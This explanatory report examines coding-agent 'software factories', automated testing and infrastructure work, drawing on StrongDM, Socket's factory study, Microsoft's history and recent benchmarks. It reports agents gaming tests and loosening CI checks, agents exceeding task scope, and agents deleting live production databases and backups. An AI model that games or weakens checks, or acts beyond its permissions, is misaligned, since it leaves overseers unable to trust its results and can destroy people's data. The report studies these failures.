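StrongDM sells software that controls who can use which computer systems. In July 2025 it set up a three-person team to see how far agents could get if nobody wrote code by hand. Justin McCarthy, the chief technology officer, described the result the following February in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026). His two rules are that people must not write the code or review it. He also says a factory has room for improvement if it spends less than $1,000 a day per engineer on tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for.

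The agents made little progress until the team added tests, and then the agents began to take shortcuts. Suppose a function should check whether an employee may open a file, and the only test uses an employee who may. An agent can pass the test by writing `return true`, which lets every employee open every file. Adding more tests is of limited help if they are in the same codebase, because the agent can rewrite a test to match faulty code.

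StrongDM's solution was to write scenarios, which describe what a user does from start to finish, and often to store them outside the codebase. McCarthy compares them to the data that AI developers hold back from training to test a model on examples it has not seen. An AI model judges how well the software handled each scenario. StrongDM calls the resulting score "satisfaction", meaning the fraction of runs across all scenarios that would probably satisfy the user.

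If the judge accepts 980 of 1,000 runs, satisfaction is 98 per cent. That number does not show how serious the 20 failures are. They might produce confusing error messages, or they might let former employees open confidential files. A company that sells security software would need to treat the second kind separately, however high the overall score.

The scenarios involve other companies' services, such as Slack, the login service Okta and Google Docs. Running thousands of tests an hour against the real services would exceed their usage limits, and some failures would be too dangerous to try. StrongDM therefore had agents build working imitations, which it calls digital twins. McCarthy says engineers had often wanted such copies but never proposed them because they would have cost too much. Automation clearly added to testing here, because cheaper code made it affordable to build test equipment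 that people had previously done without.

In *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software* (2026), Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, describes visiting the team in October 2025, three months after it started. He saw twins, or copies, of half a dozen services. As he understood it, the team gave an agent a service's public documentation and had it build an imitation. If the documentation is wrong or incomplete, the agents might write software that works with the twin but fails with the real service. Jay Taylor, who created the twins, reduced this risk by requiring them to work with the popular libraries that programmers use to connect to the real services.

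Willison thinks the most important question in software development is "how can you prove that software you are producing works" if agents write both the program and its tests. He likens the hidden scenarios to an outside QA team that tries hard to break the product, which he calls expensive but highly effective. Hiding the tests from the coding agent prevents the crudest shortcuts. But passing them shows only that the software handled the situations someone thought to include. McCarthy gives no figures for defects that customers found later.

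Willison also doubted the price. At $1,000 per working day, each engineer adds about $20,000 a month to the budget, which a company can afford only if its products are profitable enough. He managed with a $200-a-month subscription, though he did not have simulated testers running around the clock.

### Who is accountable for code that nobody has read?

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* starts from a weakness in the satisfaction score. AI models both write and judge the code, so they may miss the same problems at both stages. Human testers are useful partly because their assumptions differ from the programmer's.

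The judge can miss mistakes that come from a misunderstanding it shares with the coding agents. Suppose the agents make 100 mistakes and the judge catches nine out of ten, so ten get through. If 20 of the 100 come from a shared misunderstanding, the judge catches none of those. It still catches nine-tenths of the other 80, so 28 get through in total. Running more scenarios might catch some of the other eight, but none of the 20. Using a different company's model as the judge or having a person write the scenarios might help.

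The article identifies three legal gaps. It is unclear who would be liable if an access-control system failed because of an error that no person saw. Candidates include the engineers who designed the factory, the AI company whose model wrote the code and the company that sold the product. It is also unclear what to tell customers, since no industry standard defines a good enough satisfaction score and an auditor would have no method for assessing one. Software contracts also still contain disclaimers from when people reviewed the code.

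The liability argument is a little overstated. According to the article, no human wrote the test that validated the code, but engineers did design the specifications and curate the scenarios, so there are still human decisions to trace. Customers weren't well protected before either, because the same disclaimers already limited what they could claim for software that people had written and read. The stronger worry is that if nobody has read the code for years, the company may have no one left who can understand what went wrong after a failure.

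The article describes a hypothetical warranty that would promise a certain satisfaction score or a certain accuracy in the digital twins. No company had offered one. Insurers had no category for software that no human had reviewed, and investors might see such a promise as an unnecessary risk.

### Thirty agents on a schedule

The most detailed figures come from factories that kept human approval. In *Instant Software Factories* (2026), Wenxin Jiang and Mikola Lysenko of Socket, a software-security company, studied two such factories that belong to one organisation. The larger factory maintains a command-line tool that applies security patches to the outside packages a program depends on. The tool has to work with about 20 package managers, the programs that install such packages.

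Over 11 days, the operators introduced about 30 agents, each with a standing objective such as finding bugs or improving continuous integration. Each agent starts at a set time, reads the project's page on GitHub, a website where programmers share and discuss code, does one limited task and stops. It remembers nothing between runs, and no central program coordinates the group. The agents respond to the bug reports, pull requests and test results that others have left.

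Merged pull requests rose from 2.2 a day to about 35, with a peak of 115 on the ninth day. Agents also filed 95 per cent of the 704 new issues, which are reports of bugs or other work needed. Merged changes closed 450 of the issues as fixed, half of them within 46 hours. On one sampled day, the agents cost about $17 per merged pull request, not counting continuous integration (CI).

Because the agents find most of their own work, the number of issues they fix is a poor measure of progress. The bugs may well be real, but some might never have bothered a customer. At first the agents found bugs faster than they fixed them, and open issues climbed to 323 before falling to about 140. A manager would have thought the product was getting worse if they looked only at open issues, or that the work was going extremely well if they looked only at merges.

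At least 25 of the 450 fixes, or 5.6 per cent, were faulty. Seventeen broke another case of the same problem and eight left part of it unrepaired. None of the issues was reopened, so the usual method of counting reopened issues would have shown no failed repairs. Twenty-two of the faults were found within a day of merging, mostly by the bug-hunting agents. A short delay before release allowed the factory to correct 14 of them before they reached users. Seven faults shipped uncorrected. Jiang and Lysenko subtract these from the 425 fixes that had shipped, which leaves at most 418.

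The agents changed the checks as well as the product. They wrote 40 of the 58 pull requests that altered the CI instructions, and seven of their changes made the checks looser. In one case, agents sped up CI by running some full-system tests at night instead of before merging, which meant that certain breakages would show up only after the merge. Jiang and Lysenko found no sign of intentional cheating, but they did not test whether looser checks led to faulty fixes. People reviewed the CI changes, and the human maintainer made all 16 changes to the agents' own instructions.

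A second person approved 534 of the 541 merged pull requests. But one reviewer approved 502 without asking for any changes, and at least some of the faulty fixes must have been among them. The workload helps explain this. At ten minutes each, 35 pull requests take nearly six hours to review, and the 115 merged on the busiest day would have taken 19 hours. Automatic checks seem to have filtered out more than human review did. A merge queue, which tests changes again just before they are merged, rejected 29 failing pull requests from agents and delayed the others by a median of 26 minutes.

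The second factory was less successful. Its agents repaired the software that tests security patches for open-source packages. They took their work from a shared database, and one agent judged the fixes before a person approved them. The factory spent $869 on 21 merged fixes, or $41 each, and resolved 16 per cent of the types of defect on its list. People had to amend seven of the fixes. When the researchers replayed 14 of the 21, the problem returned in three. The operators stopped the agents on day 16.

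Jiang and Lysenko observed both factories for under three weeks, while the operators were still adding agents and changing their instructions, so they do not claim that the agents alone caused the rise in merges. They had no comparison group. AI models did some of the classifying, and the count of faulty fixes includes only detected ones. Jiang and Lysenko also introduce a 1,400-word prompt that should set up a similar factory in a single session, but they have not evaluated it yet. They plan to test whether checks that agents cannot see or edit would reduce faulty fixes.

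### Does more code mean more delivered software?

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company for 28 months. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with the help of AI. The company reached the target ten months later. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, by which time AI was writing about 90 per cent of them.

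Announcing the target had little effect. Developers' output rose by about 12 per cent when they began using AI and kept growing as they used it more. A comparison of developers with their colleagues in the same month estimated that their own use of AI multiplied output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once in early 2026, so the comparison could not show how much of it was due to AI. Adopting AI raised output by 44 per cent in repositories created since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12 per cent in older ones.

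The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance. Some of the extra fixes may have repaired mistakes in the new AI-written code, but the data could not show whether they did.

Reviewing did not keep up with the number of pull requests, which rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. Setting the early total at 100 converts the company's shares into rough quantities.

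| Pull requests | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19 | 260 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

People therefore reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, while the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. Most of the additional human reviews were approvals without comment. After adjusting for size, AI-written pull requests also took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to merging. Late in the study, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval. It thus increasingly went without human approval, which rarely changed anything at the factory that kept it.

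The thinner review did not cause an obvious fall in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these crude measures miss defects that nobody has traced to a particular change and code that will be hard to modify in two years. He and colleagues also regard the company as a best case because it did not limit spending on AI tools.

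A similar pattern appears in public code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter in open-source AI projects. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes that showed no trace of AI. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with such traces, though this gap disappears if each contributor counts equally. The rate was below 30 per cent for changes by the most automated contributors, whom the paper calls fleet operators. Other people reviewed only about half of these contributors' changes even before coding agents arrived, so the agents do not explain the whole difference.

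More merged code does not necessarily give users more software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) compared over 100,000 GitHub developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. Using all the AI tools together raised commits (small recorded changes to code) by 180 per cent, the number of projects a developer worked on by 50 per cent and releases by 30 per cent.

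Comparing the 180 per cent increase in commits with the 30 per cent increase in releases is slightly unfair. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for autonomous agents, because those agents cannot release software themselves. Without them, the increase in commits is 140 per cent, which is still far larger than the increase in releases. Interactive agents alone raised the number of lines written by 741 per cent, pull requests by 65 per cent and releases by 20 per cent.

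Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines AI's output with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that additional code is a poor replacement for human work later on. If code *X* and human effort *H* both start at 1 and have equal weight (an assumption made here to keep the example simple), one stage of such a model produces

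***Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)**

Doubling *X* while *H* stays the same raises *Y* from 1 to 1.21. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise it only to 1.26. In this example, a company that has already doubled its coding gains very little by doubling it again unless it also speeds up reviewing, testing or releasing.

The number of releases is an imperfect measure of delivery. A team that releases monthly may put twice as many features into each version without releasing more often, and many companies update online services without numbered releases. The study also covers only public projects, so it misses most of the software businesses write for themselves. Demirer and colleagues therefore also looked at four app marketplaces. New apps had become more common in most of them since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any. Either many of the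 additional apps were poor, or people had not found them yet.

Together, the two studies suggest that AI has increased the amount of delivered software, but by much less than it has increased the amount of code. That gap should narrow as agents take on more of the later stages. The data end in early 2026, and both coding agents and the factories around them have improved since. It will be harder to increase the time that customers have for new software.

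### What people still do

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team at OpenAI that spent five months building a product with no manually written code, under the principle "Humans steer. Agents execute." The team estimated that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long. In a later talk, summarised in AI Engineer's *Harness Engineering*, Ryan Lopopolo named human time and attention among the main limits now on such a team. Spotify's chief architect reached a similar conclusion. Anthropic (2026), introducing his talk, reports that 96 per cent of Spotify's engineers code with AI and that pull requests have become 60 per cent more frequent, so the constraint has moved from writing code to orchestrating it.

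| Task | What people still do | Is the human part shrinking? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Finish or correct what agents cannot | Yes, and almost gone in the most automated teams |
| Finding and reporting bugs | Decide which ones matter | Yes, at least where agents search for bugs all day |
| Reviewing changes | Approve many and comment on few | Less work per change, but more in total so far |
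| Directing agents | Write specifications, scenarios and instructions | Probably growing |
| Deciding what to build | Choose among far more possible features | Probably growing |

Human coding work has shrunk most clearly. It is less clear whether review work has shrunk, because reviewers are spending less time on each change while the number of changes rises. An employer could quickly cut total review time by no longer requiring human approval, as StrongDM did. It could do this without a better coding agent if it trusted its automatic checks enough or was willing to accept more mistakes.

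Directing agents takes skill but may not take many people. StrongDM had three engineers doing this, and in the larger of the two factories that Jiang and Lysenko studied, one maintainer made every change to the instructions for about 30 agents. Parts of this work could be automated too. Uber's assistant already helps write specifications, and the company plans to have agents' instructions updated automatically from records of what went wrong.

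Deciding what to build is harder to hand over to agents. Uber cannot test every feature its agents could build, because each experiment needs enough riders to give a clear result, so someone has to choose which features to try. When a feature took months to build, the time needed ruled out most ideas before anyone had to argue about whether riders would want them.

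## Which testing tasks are automated first?

The table below ranks six QA tasks by their exposure to automation. A task is more exposed if it is well specified, if checking the result takes little time or money, and if a mistake does little damage.

| Exposure | Task | How well specified is it? | How cheaply can anyone check the result? | What does a mistake cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (highest) | Running scripted checks by hand | Fully, as steps with an expected result | Very cheaply, by repeating the check | Usually little, since another check may catch the defect |
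| 2 | Writing automated tests | Well, if there is a specification or working code | Cheaply for whether the test runs, less so for whether it checks the right thing | False confidence until someone notices the gap |
| 3 | Repairing unreliable tests | The symptom is clear but the cause is not | Cheaply, by running the test many times | A weakened test may hide a real defect |
| 4 | Exploratory testing | Hardly at all | Cheaply for each bug found, but hardly at all for bugs missed | Anything from a spelling mistake to a data leak |
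| 5 | Approving a release | Partly, through rules about known defects | Often only once customers use the product | High, unless the company can withdraw the release quickly |
| 6 (lowest) | Deciding what counts as correct | Hardly at all, since this task produces the specification | Expensively, by asking customers or experts | High, because the error spreads to both code and tests |

This order is a judgement, and some neighbouring tasks are close. Exploratory testing, in which a tester looks for failures that no script covers, ranks higher than might be expected for a task that needs imagination. A bug may be hard to find, but a programmer can verify the report by following the steps and watching the program fail. This is one reason agents could file most of the bug reports in the larger factory that Jiang and Lysenko studied. An agent that reports nothing is much harder to check, since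 the program may be sound or the agent may have looked in the wrong places.

Approving a release is more exposed to automation where the company can undo a mistake. A company can show a new version of its website to one customer in a hundred and withdraw it within minutes, so automatic approval is a modest risk. The risk is far greater for the maker of a medical device.

An unreliable test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. Checking a repair takes only computer time, since it means rerunning the test. If the test used to fail on 5 per cent of runs, the chance of 100 passes in a row without a real repair is 0.95¹⁰⁰, about 0.6 per cent. But an agent could also get 100 passes by deleting the test's checks.

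### The test oracle problem

A test needs an oracle, a source of correct results, and often there isn't one. Suppose a shop asks for a feature that accepts returns "within 30 days". The shop means 30 days from delivery, but a coding agent assumes 30 days from the order and writes:

`accept_return = days_since_order <= 30`

The agent then writes a test in which a customer orders a coat on 1 March, receives it on 10 March and asks to return it on 5 April. The order is 35 days old, so the test checks that the program refuses the return. The program does, and the test passes. But the coat arrived only 26 days earlier, so the shop should have accepted the return.

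The usual measures of test quality do not reveal the problem. Coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, is 100 per cent. Mutation testing, which plants small defects and counts how many the tests catch, may also give a high score. If a researcher changes the 30 to 40, the program accepts the coat and the test fails, so the defect counts as caught. Hidden scenarios like StrongDM's would not help if the person writing them also counted from the order date.

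Tests that an agent writes from existing code are especially prone to this. According to *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026), language models tend to write tests that expect a program's current behaviour, even if that behaviour is wrong. In one experiment the paper describes, generating tests from faulty code reduced the share of faults the tests caught from 25 to about 14 per cent. A manager who judges tests by whether they pass and how much code they cover would not notice this problem.

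One remedy is to have the model work out the expected result from the requirement, without seeing the code. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) tried this with five language models and ten real bugs. The models' answers agreed more closely with the requirement than with what the software did. But ten bugs is a small sample, and the researchers had first turned each bug fix into a written requirement by hand. In the shop example, a second agent that reads only "within 30 days" might also count from the order, so somebody has to notice that the phrase is ambiguous and ask what it means.

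### Microsoft's testers

Test automation began long before coding agents, and at first it created a new kind of job. In Microsoft's *changes in test*, an employee recalls a time when programmers wrote code and testers "played with the program all day long and reported bugs". Microsoft and others then set out to automate all their tests. The remaining manual work was mostly "scouting" to learn what the automated tests should do. Testers who liked programming were thriving, but others felt under pressure.

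Microsoft called its test programmers software development engineers in test, or SDETs. Gergely explains in *How Microsoft does Quality Assurance (QA)* that they wrote tests and testing tools but generally not the product itself. He was a developer at Skype, which Microsoft owned, and in 2012 his team had 12 developers and six SDETs. That ratio was common at Microsoft until about 2014. The SDETs also checked features by hand, and a feature could pass between developers and SDETs several times before both were satisfied.

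In 2014 Gergely joined a Skype team that was trying to release more often. Waiting a day or two for a tester to check each change was too slow, so the team quietly had everyone write product code and tests. Other web teams did the same, and in mid-2014 Microsoft formally retired the SDET role. That July Satya Nadella, the new chief executive, said that with cloud software it often made sense for developers, rather than a separate team, to test and fix bugs, according to Bloomberg News' *CEO outlines new vision for Microsoft* (2014).

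The usual date of 2014 is therefore right for the formal decision, but the merger took years. Some web teams had merged the roles before then, while the group behind Visual Studio Team Services, an online service for programmers, started in about 2015.

Many testers lost their jobs. Microsoft announced 18,000 job cuts in July 2014, including 12,500 in its Nokia phone business. The jobs site Dice (2014) relayed a report that test engineers were among the hardest hit, particularly in Windows. These accounts don't include the number of testers cut, but it cannot have been more than about 5,500 outside the Nokia business. Other testers changed roles. In Microsoft's *Not a tester any more*, one former tester describes working happily as a developer and spending half the time on tools for running software.

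In 2014 Microsoft gave the work of writing tests to developers; it did not replace testers with machines. The automated tests already existed, and the SDETs had written many of them. The change moved the work away from the factory model and closer to craft. The testers were vulnerable because the company had made testing a separate role and then found that the hand-offs slowed it down. Bing, the search engine whose team apparently inspired the change, kept some QA staff to try the product as a customer would, which fits the ranking of exploratory testing below test-writing.

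In Microsoft's *How we approach testing VSTS to enable continuous delivery* (2017), Brian Harry, who led the Visual Studio Team Services group, explains that the group had tens of thousands of tests, most of which exercised the whole product. A full run took most of a day. People then spent hours sorting out false alarms, and days or weeks repairing tests that a legitimate change had broken. Many tests also paused for a fixed five seconds to let the screen update, which wasted time and still wasn't long enough if the network was slow.

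The group replaced these tests with smaller ones, most of which did not need the whole product running. By 2017 it was running about 45,300 tests about 450 times a day, or 20 million test executions a day. Harry thought the change was worthwhile but called it a massive investment. In some three-week periods, it took up most of a team's time.

The group also automated part of the work on unreliable tests. A program took a version of the software that had already passed, ran every test on it again and disabled any that now failed. It filed a bug report for each disabled test and turned the test back on once someone resolved the report. The reports in one batch of 170 took an average of 3.75 days to resolve, and a few revealed real faults in the product. By 2017, software could find unreliable tests, but people still had to repair them. There is less evidence about how well coding agents repair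 unreliable tests than about how well they write new tests.

Accounts differ on whether quality suffered. Business Insider's *One of Satya Nadella's key changes at Microsoft could be backfiring* reports complaints that Microsoft's products felt unfinished after the cuts and that the company had made the change too fast. Gergely gathers that the transition went fine, and Harry reports better quality, although neither gives defect figures from before and after. They may all be right, because they describe different products. Gergely says that Windows needs a different approach to quality from an online service that can release every day.

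### How many defects do agents' tests catch?

Coding agents can now write unit tests, which check one small part of a program at a time, about as well as people. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) compares three agents with human programmers. Claude's tests caught 75 per cent of the defects planted in the code, Cursor's 65 per cent, Codex's 55 per cent and the human tests 57 per cent. Claude took nearly 38 minutes and Codex under three, so effort may explain some of the difference between agents. About 14 per cent of both Claude's tests and the human ones were vacuous, meaning they did not really test the code.

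Agents also add tests when they repair bugs in existing programs. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) planted defects in code that agents had just changed, and the agents' own tests caught 68 per cent of them. But only about 5 per cent of all the planted defects were caught by the agents' tests and missed by both the project's existing tests and the reference tests for the repair. In ordinary work, somebody has to write the reference tests. An agent whose tests catch mostly the same defects adds little protection, but it may displace that person's work.

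Writing tests for a whole program before any code exists is harder. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) gave agents detailed specifications of 165 open-source applications and asked for a complete set of tests. It then ran the tests on altered versions of each application, each breaking one requirement.

| Model | Planted defects caught | Tests that accept the correct program | Cost per application | Reference tests passed by programs the model wrote itself |
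|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | $10.56 | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | $2.18 | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | $1.63 | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | $0.89 | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | $0.14 | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | $0.03 | 65.4% |

The better agents seldom misunderstood the specification, since nearly all their tests accepted the correct program. They missed defects mainly because they tried too few combinations of inputs. One application had to accept several files at once, and the altered version ignored the second. Claude Opus 5 tested it with two files and caught the defect, while GPT-5.6 Sol tested it with only one and missed it. Letting the agents run the correct program made no difference to their scores.

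Egashira and colleagues conclude that "agents can build software they cannot verify", and that fully autonomous development of new software remains out of reach until this changes. The gap between writing programs and testing them goes against the idea that testing is the easier work to automate. But the scores don't show that agents test worse than people, because no human testers took part. The reference tests came from an earlier benchmark, for which a coding agent wrote them using each project's own tests and a working program. The researchers designed the defects to be hard to find. Almost three-quarters of the defects made exactly one reference test fail, out of a typical 679, whereas a cruder mistake would often break many.

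The scores also rise with spending. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 31 to 47 per cent when the researchers raised its reasoning effort from low to very high, at a cost of $2.40 per application. Trying more combinations of inputs takes patience but little creativity, so testers may not keep their advantage at it for long. Deciding what the specification should say is a different task, which the agents in this benchmark never had to do.

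### Square Enix and game testing

Game studios have relied less on automated tests than other software companies. Some of Gergely's colleagues at Skype came from the games industry, where developers typically did not write automated tests. A script that presses the same buttons in the same order can fail when a designer moves a wall, so studios have had good reason to keep people running even routine checks.

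Square Enix, the Japanese publisher of Final Fantasy, announced in November 2025 that it aimed to have generative AI do 70 per cent of its QA and debugging by the end of 2027, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Square Enix says it wants generative AI to be doing 70%*. It was working on the technology with a laboratory at the University of Tokyo.

Square Enix has since won public funding from Japan's economy ministry for a "next-generation" QA platform, according to *Noch mehr KI* (Christian, 2026), an article on a German games site. The project aims to fully automate testing, from designing tests and playing the game to spotting graphical faults and checking text. At a Google event in Tokyo that summer, Takeshi Aramaki, who runs the company's AI and engine division, showed a video of Google's Gemini testing a game. *Square Enix debuts AI-powered QA testing platform* (Automaton, 2026) reports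 that the AI interprets what is on the screen and operates the controller. This makes it possible to automate routine checks that varied too much for a script.

Christian gives no figure for how much QA the tool already does. The deadline is a year away, nine months after the end of the business plan covered by Square Enix's *Progress Report on the Medium-Term Business Plan* (2026). The announcements so far show that the project is active, but they don't show that it is on track to reach 70 per cent by the deadline.

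Square Enix's 70 per cent target could refer to the number of tests or to the hours spent on them. Suppose a game needs 700 routine checks that take three minutes each and 300 exploratory sessions of half an hour. Automating all the routine checks would cover 70 per cent of the tests but only 19 per cent of the hours (35 of 185). PC Gamer's *Square Enix aims to have AI doing 70% of its QA work* argues that the company could hardly meet its target without laying off most of its QA staff. That is plausible if the target means 70 per cent of hours and the amount of testing stays the same, but much less likely if the target counts tests or the studio uses the time saved to test more.

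Other Japanese studios are adopting AI quickly. TechSpot's *Almost 86% of Japanese game developers are using AI in their workflows* (2026) reports an industry survey in which almost 86 per cent of game developers used AI in their work, up from 51 per cent in 2025. The figure covers all uses of AI, so it does not measure how much testing has changed.

### Does cheap code make testers more valuable?

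Some people argue that if agents produce far more code, someone has to decide what it should do and whether it is fit to release, so demand for testers with good judgement should rise rather than fall. TestSuiteBench's results support the first part of this argument, because agents wrote programs more successfully than they tested them.

Extra work is more likely to save testers' jobs if much of the role is judgement. Suppose agents take over the scripted checks and test-writing that fill 70 per cent of a tester's week, leaving the 30 per cent that is judgement. If the number of changes triples and each needs as much judgement as before, the company needs 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 testers for every one it needed before. If judgement were only 10 per cent of the role, it would need 0.3.

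But companies may not pay for that much judgement. When the number of pull requests tripled at the firm that He and colleagues studied, people reviewed only about 2.4 times as many as before. If testing followed the same pattern, the first company would need 0.72 of a tester and the second 0.24.

The judgement need not come from testers either. Microsoft gave most of its SDETs' work to developers, and a company could also ask a product manager or the support staff what counts as correct. In the returns example, the person who answers customers' complaints probably knows more about the 30-day rule than anyone in QA. Testers do have an advantage in thinking of ways a program could fail. When Gergely worked alongside SDETs, he found that he was good at making a feature work, while they were good at pointing out cases he had not considered.

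Code that is easier to produce should therefore make this skill more valuable, but this mainly helps testers who already have it and work in roles that use it. Testers whose employers have only asked them to follow a script will find it harder to prove that they can do more. New testers may also lose a way of learning. Running routine checks is dull, but it teaches people how a product behaves and where it tends to break. If agents do all of these checks, experienced testers could become scarcer even as companies employ fewer testers overall.

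## Which infrastructure tasks are automated first?

The table below ranks seven infrastructure tasks by the same criteria as the testing tasks: how well they are specified, how easy the results are to check, and how much harm a mistake can do. The potential harm matters more here because many infrastructure tasks change systems while customers are using them.

| Exposure | Task | What makes it easy to automate | What holds automation back |
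|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (highest) | Updating dependencies, the outside packages a program uses | CI tests the new version before customers receive it | The new version may behave differently in a case no test covers |
| 2 | Setting up servers from templates | The template describes the result, and nobody relies on a new server yet | A security gap may go unnoticed for months |
| 3 | Maintaining build pipelines | A broken build is obvious, and rerunning it checks the repair | An agent can make a build pass by removing a check |
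| 4 | Sorting alerts | The agent only has to read and group messages | An overlooked alert delays the response to an outage |
| 5 | Moving systems between platforms | The old system shows what the new one should do | Data may go missing, and moving back is difficult once customers use the new system |
| 6 | Handling outages | Monitoring shows whether the service is running again | The cause is unclear, and a wrong repair can make the outage worse |
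| 7 (lowest) | Planning capacity and architecture | Agents can draft and compare plans | It may take a year to find out whether the plan was right |

The two ends of this ranking are more certain than the middle. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 69 kinds of development and infrastructure task, often with deliberately vague instructions. Agents went beyond what the task required in 16 per cent of runs for release pipelines, 38 per cent for dependencies, 60 per cent for deploying software and directing traffic, and 77 per cent for server capacity and monitoring. A dependency is usually one line in one project's files, whereas traffic and capacity settings affect many programs. Most of the models were small, so the order is more informative than the percentages.

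By this measure, dependencies should rank below pipelines, but I put them first because a bad update usually fails in CI, where it harms nobody, and because companies such as Spotify already merge huge numbers of routine maintenance changes without human review. Pipelines rank lower because they contain the checks that everything else depends on, and agents loosened those checks seven times in the larger factory that Jiang and Lysenko studied.

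### Servers as text

Administrators used to set up a server by logging in and typing commands, and often the only record of what they had done was the server itself. With infrastructure as code, an engineer writes a text file that describes the servers, networks and permissions the company wants. A tool such as Terraform compares the file with what exists and makes the necessary changes. To go from four servers to six, the engineer might edit a single line:

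`server_count = 6`

Infrastructure as code turned much of server administration into editing files, which a coding agent can do. Each edit goes through a pull request and CI like any other code change. Terraform can list the changes it would make before it makes them, and the old version of the file stays in version control.

These checks have limits. According to *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2026), a correct Terraform file must have valid syntax, match the cloud provider's current options, refer consistently to other parts of the system and obey the company's policies. Amazon's cloud alone offers over 1,000 types of resource. *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (2026) compares seven models and concludes that a valid file may not be executable, and an executable file may not be secure. For example, an agent could create storage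 for a shop's customer invoices and leave it open to the public. The file would run and the shop would work, so the mistake could go unnoticed until a stranger found the invoices.

Much manual administration, including the dullest infrastructure work, disappeared before coding agents arrived, mostly because ordinary programs and outside suppliers took it over. Cloud providers rent out servers by the minute and replace broken hardware, and many also run databases for their customers, including backups and security updates. DevOps, a movement that began in the late 2000s, gave the teams that write software more responsibility for running it. Developers who had to release their own code wrote scripts to do it instead of sending instructions to a separate operations department.

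### Larson's two migrations

In *Judgment and creativity are all you need*, Will Larson compares infrastructure migrations he helped lead at Uber in 2014 and at the credit-card company Imprint in 2026.

| | Uber, 2014 | Imprint, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the team did | Built a platform for running services and moved hundreds of services onto it | Moved all services and databases to automatic release |
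| Main team | About three engineers | About three engineers |
| Time | Less than six months | Three months for most of the work |
| Existing tools | Few, since Kubernetes barely existed | Kubernetes and other mature tools |
| How engineers spent their time | Mostly on implementing decisions | Mostly on design and reviewing agents' pull requests |

(Kubernetes is a system that decides which server runs which program and restarts programs that fail.)

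The comparison can't show how much time the agents saved. Uber's engineers had to build things that Imprint's could download, and the two companies had different systems to move. The change in how the engineers spent their days is more convincing evidence, because turning a design into code is the work a coding agent does. Agents took over tasks within the role, but the team was no smaller.

The Imprint migration also permanently replaced a routine manual task. When Larson joined, people released each change by hand. Ten months later, most changes went live automatically once someone had reviewed and merged the pull request. The new system first releases each change to a canary, a small part of the live service, and checks its health every minute for half an hour. Few engineers would carry out 30 checks after every release, but an ordinary program can do so without an agent. A company can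 therefore use agents to build automation once and then run it without them, which is cheaper and more predictable than asking an agent to make the same decision every day.

### Why companies hesitate

In the earlier example of a 2-hour task, handing the work to an agent saved an average of 1.05 hours. Suppose that one time in 1,000 the agent also destroys data that staff need 2,000 hours to reconstruct. This adds an average of 2 hours of work per task, which is more than the agent saves, so the company is better off without it.

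People destroy data too. Ji and colleagues modelled some of their tasks on a 2017 accident in which GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, deleted its own live database. If an engineer makes such a mistake once in 2,000 tasks, the expected loss is 2 hours with the agent and 1 hour without it. The agent then roughly breaks even. Few companies know either error rate, and a cautious manager will probably assume the worst about the agent.

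Testing an infrastructure change before release is less useful than it could be because test environments usually have less traffic than live ones, made-up customers and none of the odd settings that build up over the years. Researchers also find live environments hard to reproduce. *DevOps-Gym* (2026), a set of build, monitoring and repair tasks, left out infrastructure management because it depends on outside systems that keep changing, according to *FDE-Bench* (2026).

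In April 2026, a coding agent was working for PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental businesses rely on. Its task concerned the staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. Ji and colleagues report that it acted on the live system instead and deleted the company's database and the backups of its storage volume. The deletion took nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026).

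In July, an agent running on Claude Opus 5 also mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, writes that backups recovered only part of the data, and blames the agent's unrestricted rights.

In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, the security company Cyera counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker. But Cyera sells protection against this kind of damage, and the count can't be turned into a failure rate without knowing how many tasks agents completed safely.

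### Making mistakes cheaper

Limited permissions would have been the simplest protection in both accidents. If an agent's password works only in the test environment, the agent can't delete the live database, however badly it misunderstands the task.

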